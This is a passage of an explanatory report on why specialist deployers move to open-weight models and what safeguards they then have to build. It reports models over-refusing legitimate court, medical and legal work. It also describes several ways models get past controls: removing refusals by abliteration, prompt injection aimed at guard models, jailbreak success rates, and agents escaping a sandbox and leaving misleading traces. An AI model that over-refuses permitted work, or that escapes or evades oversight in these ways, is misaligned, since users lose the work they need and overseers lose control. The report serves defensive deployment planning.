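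The introduction's effect varied widely by model. Apertus 8B's refusals in French rose from 1.1% to 19.3%, while Gemma and Qwen refused under 1% of paragraphs with or without it. In a separate test on harmless questions about violence, sex and crime, both the supreme-court introduction and a simpler "I am a defense lawyer" raised refusals in every model except Qwen. For two of the models, politely giving a legal context caused more refusals than an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions. Older models also refused student security defenders more often when the students said their work was authorised.

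However, Llama 3.3's refusals halved when Wuhrmann and colleagues gave it a one-sentence standing instruction that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. That instruction described the model's job, whereas the introduction that backfired made a claim about the user that anyone could make. The models also differed greatly in size, so a law office would have to test both wordings on its own model.

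Wuhrmann and colleagues then used abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it from the model. Llama's refusal rate on the court's passages fell from 6.8% to zero, and its warning rate fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. The altered model scored 5 to 7 points lower on a truthfulness test and became much more likely to help with harmful requests. The researchers did not release the altered model and restricted access to it.

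Switching to Qwen would have been simpler, since it neither refused nor added warnings. But the researchers didn't assess whether Qwen's legal translations were good enough, and the court had chosen its model before the test. Still, an advantage of open weights is that a court can try several models on the same confidential files without sending them to several companies.

The court already ran its own models for data protection when refusals became a problem, and running them itself meant it could fix the problem. This reverses the usual story, in which refusals prompt the move to open weights. Refusals could still help keep such a court on open weights after it had moved for other reasons. No prosecutor, defence lawyer or document-review firm has given a comparable account of leaving a hosted model because it refused to process evidence of violence or abuse.

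### Conditions on medical and legal advice

Providers' rules on professional advice could in principle push deployers away too. Anthropic requires expert review of medical advice, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require a qualified professional to check a chatbot's legal advice before anyone acts on it.

These rules restrict how people use an answer rather than what they can ask. A hospital or law firm already employs the professionals who would check the answers, and would usually want them to do so anyway. The rules are a bigger obstacle to a company that wants to advise the public directly, such as one whose app tells tenants whether to sue their landlord. An open model would free that company from the provider's rules, but laws about who may practise law or medicine would still apply.

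A model may also decline to act as a professional but still help with the substance. Best Law Firms reports that when prosecutors in the Heppner case asked Claude about legal advice, it replied, "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice or recommendations". Heppner had still used Claude to produce the documents that the prosecutors wanted to read. Counting such disclaimers as refusals in a survey would greatly overstate how often models refuse to help lawyers.

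### Why other businesses choose open weights

Spending data show a modest rise in the use of open models and no sign that businesses are abandoning the large American providers. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, tracks what its customers pay for AI. According to Nolan, the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. In July alone, Anthropic's share of businesses rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7%.

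Businesses seem to be adding open models more than replacing hosted ones. They could be doing this to save money on routine work, or to send refused requests to an open model and everything else to Claude. The Ramp figures can't show which reason applies. They also miss a hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own server, because it doesn't pay a platform.

Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's business customers bought from Anthropic, which suggests that its biology restrictions could have driven away only a small share of Anthropic's business customers. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes the low share to price, since Fable 5 cost twice as much as its OpenAI rival and most companies found a cheaper model good enough. Some laboratories may also have avoided Fable 5 because it wouldn't answer their questions, but stayed with Anthropic.

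Executives mostly cite cost when explaining the shift to open models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the chief executive of the software company Kong says use of open weights surged because the leading models are "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use.

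In addition to price, Nolan cites companies' ability to fine-tune open models more freely, control them more closely, and be surer that their data isn't training a competing product. Refusals aren't among the reasons she gives. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told her that many companies were fine-tuning open models on specialised data for their own industries.

All of this evidence covers businesses in general, and most of them have little reason to ask about toxins or sexual violence. These figures would look the same even if refusals were the deciding reason for a few hundred specialist laboratories to leave. But because cost is also a strong motive, a specialist deployer's move to open weights is poor evidence that refusals caused it, unless something else points to them.

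### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Businesses got another reason to consider open weights in June 2026, when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. According to Louie, in *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related restricted model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

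The government was apparently worried that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, though biologists were complaining that same week that they blocked too much. Anthropic believed that another company had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, but said the method exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. More than 80 security executives and technical leaders signed an open letter asking the department to lift the restrictions.

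Other Claude models remained available, so a deployer could fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology users already had to. The model that was shut down was available again by July, when Okonkwo and colleagues tested it. But for a few weeks deployers could easily imagine a longer or broader shutdown, especially outside the United States. The Magdeburg hospital and the Swiss court had both started running their own models in 2025, and the order could not have affected them.

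Louie predicted that businesses would sign more backup contracts and test self-hosted models sooner. He advised them to keep their prompts and tests independent of any one provider, and to practise switching every quarter. Downloaded weights are an obvious safeguard because no government can switch off every copy, although a government could still restrict their use. He noted that the best open models were well behind Fable 5 at the time, so a deployer would have to decide in advance which tasks could run at lower quality.

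No named health, laboratory or legal deployer has said that it started self-hosting because of the withdrawal. For a European laboratory that started self-hosting that month, the withdrawal would have been a possible motive, along with the biology blocks and the 30-day retention rule.

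## What must a deployer build to replace the provider's safeguards?

A deployer that runs its own model has to write its own rules, install software to enforce them, and find people to handle what the software gets wrong. Much of the software is free, but many organisations seem to skip the work. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that companies are adopting open weights without addressing the risks.

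The amount of work depends on who uses the model and what it can reach. Four hypothetical services have quite different needs:

| | Incident-response tool | Clinical assistant | Legal document reviewer | Public fiction service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A few vetted analysts | Hospital staff | Lawyers on one case | Anyone who signs up |
| What to refuse | Action against systems outside the investigation | Help making or delivering poisons | Very little in the files themselves | Sexual content about children |
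| Most important control | Limits on network access and credentials | Expert review of answers | Separate access for each case | Guards on requests and answers |
| Who takes hard cases | The head of the investigation | A senior doctor or pharmacist | The supervising lawyer | Trained moderators |
| Failure to fear most | An agent damages live systems | A doctor acts on wrong advice | Evidence goes missing or leaks | The service produces abusive material |

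### Deciding what to refuse

Because a deployer knows its users, it can set narrower rules than a provider writing one policy for millions of strangers. The hospital with the castor-bean patient could allow any question about how a toxin harms the body, how to detect it and how to treat it. It could refuse questions about extracting, purifying or delivering the toxin without hindering its doctors, since none of them needs to make ricin.

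The incident-response tool can't have a rule against exploit code, because the logs it reads are full of it. Its rules should instead let it analyse any attack but act only on the company's own systems. The legal review tool's rules should distinguish describing material from inventing it, so that the tool faithfully summarises a witness's account of child abuse but refuses to write a new one. The fiction service has to decide how explicit its stories may be and how to handle characters whose age is unclear.

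The deployer must also decide what the service does when a message triggers a rule. It could block the message, ask the user to clarify, send the message to a person, or answer and keep a record. A hospital that blocks a doctor's question in an emergency may do more harm than one that answers and reviews the exchange later.

An easy way to test a draft policy is to have two colleagues separately apply it to the same 50 borderline requests. Where they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and a guard model is unlikely to apply it any better. The answers they agree on can later serve as the first test set.

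### Checking the weights

In *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, Tucker (2026) described security professionals racing to find and patch holes. A deployer should therefore download a model from its developer's official account, record the exact version, and compare the file's hash with the published one. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, so changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

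The file format also matters because some older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program loads the file. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and labels. Models also come with scripts and settings, which deserve the same suspicion. The attack on Hugging Face started with a dataset that ran its own code on one of the company's machines.

A matching hash proves only that the deployer has the file the publisher posted. It can't reveal a backdoor, which is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only after a particular trigger. This is a reason for caution about models from strangers who have removed the refusals, since the deployer has to trust whoever made the change. A deployer that needs such a model could start from the official weights and remove the refusals itself, as the researchers working on the Swiss court's models did.

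### How guard models read a policy

A guard model classifies a message, and the deployer's own software determines how to handle the result. Most deployers will want to run the guard on both the request, before it reaches the main model, and the answer, before it reaches the user. The second check matters because a harmless request can lead to a harmful answer. For example, AI Dungeon's model wrote sexual scenes that players hadn't asked for.

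One type of guard has fixed categories of harm built into it. Alibaba's Qwen team trained one such guard, Qwen3Guard, on about 1.19 million examples in nine categories, including violence, sexual content, self-harm, personal information and copyright (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It labels each message safe, controversial or unsafe, and names the category.

The controversial label is for material that one service would accept and another wouldn't. To find it, the team split its training data in two. It trained two models on each half, one that leaned towards "unsafe" and one that leaned towards "safe", and had both label the other half. It marked the examples they disagreed about as controversial. A deployer can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

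Loose mode gives the deployer one adjustment, but it may not be enough. Qwen3Guard's violence category includes depictions of violence, and its sexual category covers any sexual description of a person, so the guard could flag a murder mystery or a rape trial. Loose mode helps only when the guard labels the passage controversial rather than unsafe.

Another type of guard reads a policy that the deployer writes. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes the policy and a message together, reasons about how the policy applies to the message, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The deployer can change the policy by editing its text, whereas an ordinary classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples and must be retrained when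 it changes.

The policy can be very short. The University of California San Diego's developer guide, Triton AI's *Safety and security*, gives an example with a single rule against requests for passwords or secret keys. That rule would suit a student help desk, but it would get in the way of an incident-response tool, whose users need to find out which keys an attacker stole. A tutorial called *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* suggests 400–600 tokens, divided into definitions, violations, safe content and examples. The hospital's policy on poisons might look like this in outline:

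- **Definition:** A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces.
- **Violation:** The message seeks help to extract, purify, store or deliver a toxin.
- **Safe:** The message concerns a toxin's effects, detection, treatment or prevention.
- **Examples:** "How does ricin damage cells, and how do we treat it?" is safe. "How would I purify it?" is a violation.

If the guard works, it allows the doctor's castor-bean question and cites the policy clause that permits it. Its reasoning helps the hospital find unclear wording in the policy, but it is a poor legal record. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy. The models accept only text, so they can't check a scan or a photograph.

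Writing out a chain of reasoning takes time. Several newer guards skip it and return only a number. Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes its policy as a yes-or-no question. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, a request has three parts: instructions about context and strictness, the question, and the text or image to judge. The model then gives raw scores to the words "yes" and "no", and a formula converts them into a probability:

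score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Here y is the raw score for "yes" and n the raw score for "no". Suppose the question is "Does this message seek help to make or deliver a toxin?" and the doctor's message gets y = 1 and n = 3. The result is about 0.12, so the message probably doesn't break the rule. The hospital could let through anything below 0.3, block anything above 0.8, and send the rest to a pharmacist. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small clinic could afford.

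A service with ten rules would have to ask Shieldstral ten questions. Two guards from October 2026 avoid this by scoring content against several rules at once. One is Musubi's PolicyLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters and is fast enough for live chat, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). The other is CoPE-B-S1. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) reports that adding questions leaves its cost roughly the same, apart from the longer prompt.

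The message being judged may contain instructions to the guard, such as a line at the end telling it to answer "safe". *AdaGuard* (2026) counters this by putting the policy in the system instruction, which the guard should trust, and the message in a separate area marked as untrusted. Each rule has an identifier, and the verdict lists the rules broken, so the deployer's software can block a breach of rule 3 but only log a breach of rule 7.

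A guard may also fail to apply the policy it receives. *SingGuard* (2026) points out that guards often learn to associate certain kinds of content with certain labels, so changing the policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. It addressed this by training on the same content under different policies, with the correct label changing to match. A deployer can test for the problem in the same way. The hospital could submit the castor-bean question under its own policy and then under one that forbids all discussion of toxins. If the verdict is the same both times, the guard isn't applying the policy it was given.

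### Choosing a guard

Ponak and colleagues recommend comparing guards on accuracy under the deployer's own policy, cost at its scale, speed, and how easily the deployer can adjust them. They cite the residents of Scunthorpe, England, who couldn't sign up for AOL in 1996 because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. AI Dungeon made much the same mistake with the eight-year-old laptop 25 years later.

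Large services often combine a fast guard with a slow one. OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and sends only those to its slower reasoning guard. The classifiers have to miss very little, because any message they miss never reaches the reasoning guard. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches, so a deployer that budgets only for the main model could run short of computing capacity.

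The fiction service needs speed most, because players read the text as it appears. Checking the complete answer before showing it delays every turn, and checking it afterwards lets players see harmful text. A version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the model produces it and can stop a scene midway. The hospital gets far fewer messages and can probably wait a few seconds for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose explanations would help the hospital improve the policy.

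Document length is the main difficulty for the legal reviewer. *RePolicy* (2026) lists the maximum input of Meta's Llama Guard 4 as 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. A 30,000-word bundle of witness statements would need at least five separate checks, and the guard might misjudge a passage if the text that explains it is in another part. The firm might do better to run the guard only on the lawyers' questions and the model's output, not on the documents.

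The incident-response tool may not need a guard on its input, because its logs would trigger nearly any guard and its users are a handful of known employees. Checks on the model's commands before they run would be more useful.

Guards can also help a deployer that sends a hosted model's refused requests to its own model, because they can detect refusals written in ordinary prose. Qwen3Guard reports whether an answer is a refusal, and Shieldstral can check for this too, so the router could use either to decide when to try the deployer's model.

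A deployer with enough data could train its own classifier. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A large fiction service could collect that many, but a hospital would rarely see enough real attempts to misuse its assistant.

### Controlling users and agents

Each user needs a personal login. A shared account on the ward computer would make it impossible to tell who asked about purifying ricin, or to block that person without locking out the whole department. The hospital can also give different staff different rules, so the poisons unit gets detailed answers and a visiting student gets fewer. At a law firm, people working on one client's case usually shouldn't be able to search another's. The fiction service knows much less about its users and will need age checks, limits on how fast people can send messages,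 and some way to stop a banned user from signing up again.

An agent, a model that can run commands or use other software, needs limits of its own. It should start with no internet access and then get only the connections its job requires, because it could escape through any of them. Rob Lee, former chief of research at the security-training institute SANS, notes in a post about the attack that OpenAI's models escaped through the only connection their sandbox had.

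The agent's credentials should give access only to the systems it needs and expire within hours. Keeping them hidden from the model is safer still. A separate program can hold the password, check each requested command against a list, and carry it out. The incident-response agent could then read copies of the logs without being able to change the originals, and a person could approve any action that affects a live system.

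These limits matter even when every user is honest. The logs the agent reads come from an attacker, who may have planted instructions in them (prompt injection). A legal reviewer faces the same danger from documents the other side supplies. Guards may miss a well-disguised instruction, but an agent without internet access can't email the files to anyone.

SANS also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers, because AI agents have trouble telling them from real ones. No employee has a reason to use a fake password, so any attempt to use one is a reliable warning. Decoys would also reveal when a deployer's own agent had strayed from its task.

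### Keeping logs

A useful log records who sent each request, the model's answer, the commands it ran, and the guard's decision. It should also record the versions of the model, guard and policy, which are needed to work out months later why the assistant refused a request. The people and agents being logged shouldn't be able to edit the log.

The log can become the most sensitive file in the organisation. The hospital's would contain patients' histories, the law firm's its strategy, and the security team's might contain live passwords. A deployer that left a hosted model because it retained data for 30 days would gain little by keeping its own logs indefinitely on a poorly protected server. The deployer needs to set a deletion date for the records and limit access to a few people.

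The fiction service could keep less, since most of its messages are private stories. It might store the guard's score and the rule involved, and save the text only when a message breaks a serious rule. It would then have trouble investigating complaints about anything else.

### Testing by attack

Before launch, testers should try to make the service break its rules. They could rephrase a forbidden request, spread it over several turns, translate it, hide it in a document, or present it as fiction. They should test the complete service, because a guard that works well alone can't protect the service if the software doesn't call it on the second message.

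Half of the tests should be legitimate requests from the deployer's own field, because an overly sensitive guard will bring back the refusals the organisation moved to escape. The hospital could use a year of questions to its poisons unit, with names removed. The law firm could check that summaries of violent evidence include the violence, since a model can leave it out without refusing.

The deployer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the guard, the policy or the software around them. Even a small edit to the standing instructions could matter, since one sentence halved Llama's refusals on the Swiss court's files. ROOST, a non-profit that develops free safety tools, planned a "shadow mode" for its rules program, Osprey, in 2026. This would run a new rule on real traffic without blocking anything, so staff could see what it would have caught.

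### Reviewing what the guard flags

Human review can cost more than the model. Suppose a fiction service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it misses 10 harmful messages and flags 1,089, of which 999 are harmless. Reviewing the flagged messages at two minutes each takes about 36 hours.

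Only about one flag in twelve is real, because harmful messages are so rare that even a 1% error rate on the rest produces far more false alarms. Over seven days the review takes about 254 hours. If each moderator can manage 30 hours of this work a week, the service needs eight or nine of them. The number of flags is:

flags = H × c + (N − H) × f

N is the number of messages, H the number of harmful ones, c the share of harmful messages the guard catches, and f the share of harmless ones it flags. The service could try a stricter setting, or add a slower guard that rechecks the flags before a person sees them. In this example, the second guard keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 80% of the false ones.

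| Arrangement | Flags a day | Hours of review | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,089 | 36 | 10 |
| Stricter setting (catches 95%, wrongly flags 3%) | 3,092 | 103 | 5 |
| Original guard plus a second guard | 281 | 9 | 19 |

The stricter setting takes 67 more hours a day to catch five more messages. That may be worth it for threats to a child but is hard to justify for swearing, so the service should probably set a separate threshold for each rule. Measured error rates vary widely between guards and subjects, so a deployer should use its own figures in the formula.

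At the original rates, a small hospital with 2,000 messages a day, two of them harmful, would have about 22 flagged messages to review, which would take 44 minutes. But its ordinary questions concern drugs, poisons and injuries, and if the guard wrongly flagged 10% of them, review would take nearly seven hours a day. Specialist deployers are likely to have this problem because their normal work resembles what general-purpose guards are trained to flag.

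Reading random unflagged messages is a slow way to find harmful messages the guard missed. If the fiction service's moderators read 500 a day, they would spend almost 17 hours on it and find one harmful message about every 20 days. Planting known harmful examples in the traffic gives a much faster estimate of what the guard misses, but only for the kinds of harm the testers think of.

Some flags can be handled without a person, as AI Dungeon's filter does with private stories. Human review is most useful where a mistake would be serious and the context is hard to judge, such as a message that could be a suicide note or fictional dialogue. ROOST offers a free program for human review called Coop, which organises review queues, compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and helps prepare reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It also has features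 to protect reviewers from the effects of what they see.

Reviewers in the other services need professional knowledge more than moderation training. A pharmacist, unlike a general moderator, can tell whether a question about a lethal dose makes sense for a patient on the ward. The hospital must either have a reviewer available overnight or let the assistant respond and review the exchange later.

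### Preparing for incidents

No provider watches a self-hosting deployer's traffic, so the deployer has to detect problems itself and know in advance who may act on them. In their post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack, Lee and co-authors recommend that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorized in advance to shut it down. Without that authority, a night-shift analyst might spend an hour looking for a manager while the agent keeps working.

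To recover, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS, because its staff couldn't tell stray benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder). The agents had also left misleading traces, including long monologues. A deployer should keep clean copies of its own systems, including the weights, guard and policy, and practise restoring them.

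A deployer also needs a backup for the model. Hugging Face's advice to have a tested model ready before an incident applies to deployers who have left hosted models as well as to those who still use them. If a hospital's own server fails, for example, staff could use a hosted model for questions without patient data, or a printed poisons guide.

The rest of each plan depends on the deployer. The law firm has to know how to tell a client about a leak and ask for privileged documents back. The fiction service has to preserve evidence of child abuse without circulating it among staff.

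### EU law on altered models

A deployer that moves to open weights may take on legal duties that the provider used to carry. The EU's AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model or AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital or software company that alters a model can therefore legally become a provider.

Ordinary fine-tuning almost never makes a deployer the model's provider under the EU AI Act. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a company that alters a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Computing is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training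 data. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a hospital would have to fine-tune the whole model on more than 5 trillion to exceed that threshold. Fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens of the hospital's own notes would take about 1/100,000 of the threshold amount.

Open-weight developers don't always publish how much computing they used. If the deployer can't find out or estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

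Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that it falls far below the threshold, even though it may change the model's risks more than extensive ordinary training would. The European Commission's broader criterion mentions systemic risk, and a regulator could argue that removing refusals meets it. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the computing threshold as the deciding rule, but also states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

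The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must keep an altered model in compliance if the alteration stays below the threshold and so doesn't create a new model. The original developer may not know the altered version exists.

A deployer that does cross the threshold has to document its changes, describe the data it used, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the deployer must also notify the European Commission and take on the heavier safety duties. Some developers exclude the EU from their licences. If a developer has done so clearly, the Commission regards a company that builds the model into a system and puts it into service in the EU as the model's provider, even if the company hasn't altered the model.

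A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much computing power it uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital could meet the last condition by turning a general chatbot into a tool for choosing treatments, even without changing the model's weights.

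The AI Act's high-risk duties haven't started yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that medical devices will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the existing device rules.

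Since August 2026, services have also generally had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, according to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban, effective this December, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images or other intimate content of people without their consent. A fiction service that illustrates its stories has the most reason to check its filters against that ban.

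### Medical and privacy law

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, regardless of who hosts it. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some tools that advise health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The castor-bean assistant would be more likely to qualify if it showed the doctor its sources than if it only named a dose.

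Self-hosting simplifies compliance with privacy law more than with device law. Under HIPAA, the American law on health information, a company that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a contract and share responsibility for protecting the data. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers doesn't need that contract with an AI provider, though it would still need one with a cloud company that stores the data. The hospital must also assess risks, control access, and keep records of activity, so some of the logging described above is a legal duty.

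The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as especially sensitive. A hospital must usually assess the privacy risks in writing before it starts a large project with such data. If patient data leaks, the hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, which is hard to do without logs that show what the intruder accessed.

### Lawyers' duties

American lawyers remain responsible for work they give to an AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. They must protect clients' information, supervise the people who use the tool, understand it well enough to use it competently, and check its output as closely as the task requires.

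An in-house model helps mainly with confidentiality, but the firm still has to keep one client's material away from staff working for another. A model fine-tuned on several clients' files might reveal one client's secrets to another. The opinion calls for clients' informed consent before a lawyer puts their information into a tool that learns from its inputs.

Refusals cause a particular problem in legal document review. In American federal lawsuits, a lawyer signs the response to a request for evidence, certifying that it was made after a reasonable inquiry. If the model skipped the 40 most violent emails in a batch of 10,000, the firm could hand over an incomplete set without knowing. The software should record every document the model refused or failed to process and send each one to a person.

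### Companion chatbot laws

New York and California regulate companion chatbots whether or not the model has open weights. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

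California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against showing them sexually explicit images and remind them every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

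California exempts video game characters from its companion chatbot law, but only if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation unrelated to the game. A role-play service that moved to open weights so that its characters could talk about anything would probably not qualify. If the same character remembers a player and keeps up a relationship across sessions, the service may well count as a companion.

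The service can adapt some existing rules. OpenAI has published policies for gpt-oss-safeguard that are meant to protect teenagers, including one on romantic or violent role-play. They suit the part of a service that minors can reach but would block much of what adult subscribers pay for, so the service must first establish which users are adults. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. In November 2026, OpenAI released its detection tool, along with ways to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

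## How well do deployers' own safeguards work?

Deployers' own safeguards stop most plainly harmful requests but often fail against patient attackers or well-disguised requests. Hosted safeguards fail too, although in biology and hacking they currently stop much more. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory tests of single components, such as a downloaded model or a guard. Researchers know much less about complete services with real users.

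### The downloaded model on its own

A deployer that adds no safeguards of its own relies on the refusals trained into the weights. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested those refusals in eight open-weight models. They first sent each model 1,024 separate prompts meant to make it break its rules. They then had another AI hold conversations with the models, usually for five to ten turns, adapting its approach to each reply.

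| Model | Successful attacks, single prompt | Successful attacks, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, 13% of the single-prompt attacks and 64% of the conversational attacks succeeded. Chang and colleagues describe this as a two- to tenfold increase, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. A deployer that tests only single prompts, as many benchmarks do, could badly overestimate its model's resistance.

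The exact percentages may be unreliable because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that could easily misjudge an answer, both ran the conversations and judged the results. A stronger attacker might also have succeeded more often. Gemma's good result may be partly due to its size, since a model with one billion parameters may be unable to give much harmful help even when it doesn't refuse. Cisco's researchers didn't test any hosted models for comparison. Cisco also sells protection against such attacks.

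Some model developers expect deployers to supply the missing protection. Mistral states that its model "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and Meta leaves developers who build on Llama to tailor safety to their own uses. A high attack rate is therefore a serious problem for a fiction service that runs Llama without safeguards and lets anyone sign up, but much less of one for a security team whose only users are five known analysts.

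The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested GLM-5.2, a newer model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers without extra safeguards, much as a deployer might, but tested the American hosted models with their public safeguards on. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known ways around its refusals. But it never refused any of ten long tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

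The safety nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses when users state bad intentions. That would also help explain why Hugging Face could use it. A model whose refusals of exploit code depend on the stated purpose is more useful to defenders, but also to attackers who don't reveal their purpose.

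GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking by prompt injection. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it in CAISI's tests. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American hosted ones. DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than leading American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation. For an incident-response agent that reads an intruder's files, resistance to hijacking probably matters more than a refusal to discuss malware.

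The newest open models are more capable but have weak safeguards. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so real companies should be harder targets.

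By the end of 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of UK AISI's newer simulated networks, a level no open-weight model had reached before, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In July, the institute had estimated that open models trailed the best hosted ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it could argue that even a maliciously trained copy fell short of its High capability level, but deployers of the newest open models can't assume the same, at least in hacking.

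A model that rarely complies with direct harmful requests may also have little resistance to attacks. The safety organisation FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct harmful request in its test, but attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% under attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The DeepSeek test used the developer's own online service, so renting an open model from its maker doesn't necessarily protect against these attacks.

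Anyone who controls the server can remove the refusals. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that this has become dramatically easier and more popular in recent months. At a hospital, an employee with access to the model files could swap in an altered copy. Checking the files' hash at download and regularly afterward would catch the swap.

### What guard models catch and miss

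Guard models are supposed to make up for weak refusals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), the broadest independent comparison, tested ten downloadable guards on 1,445 prompts, most of them from public collections of attacks and ordinary conversations. The prompts included 145 new ones, more than half of which disguised a harmful aim as research, business or some other plausible activity.

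| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
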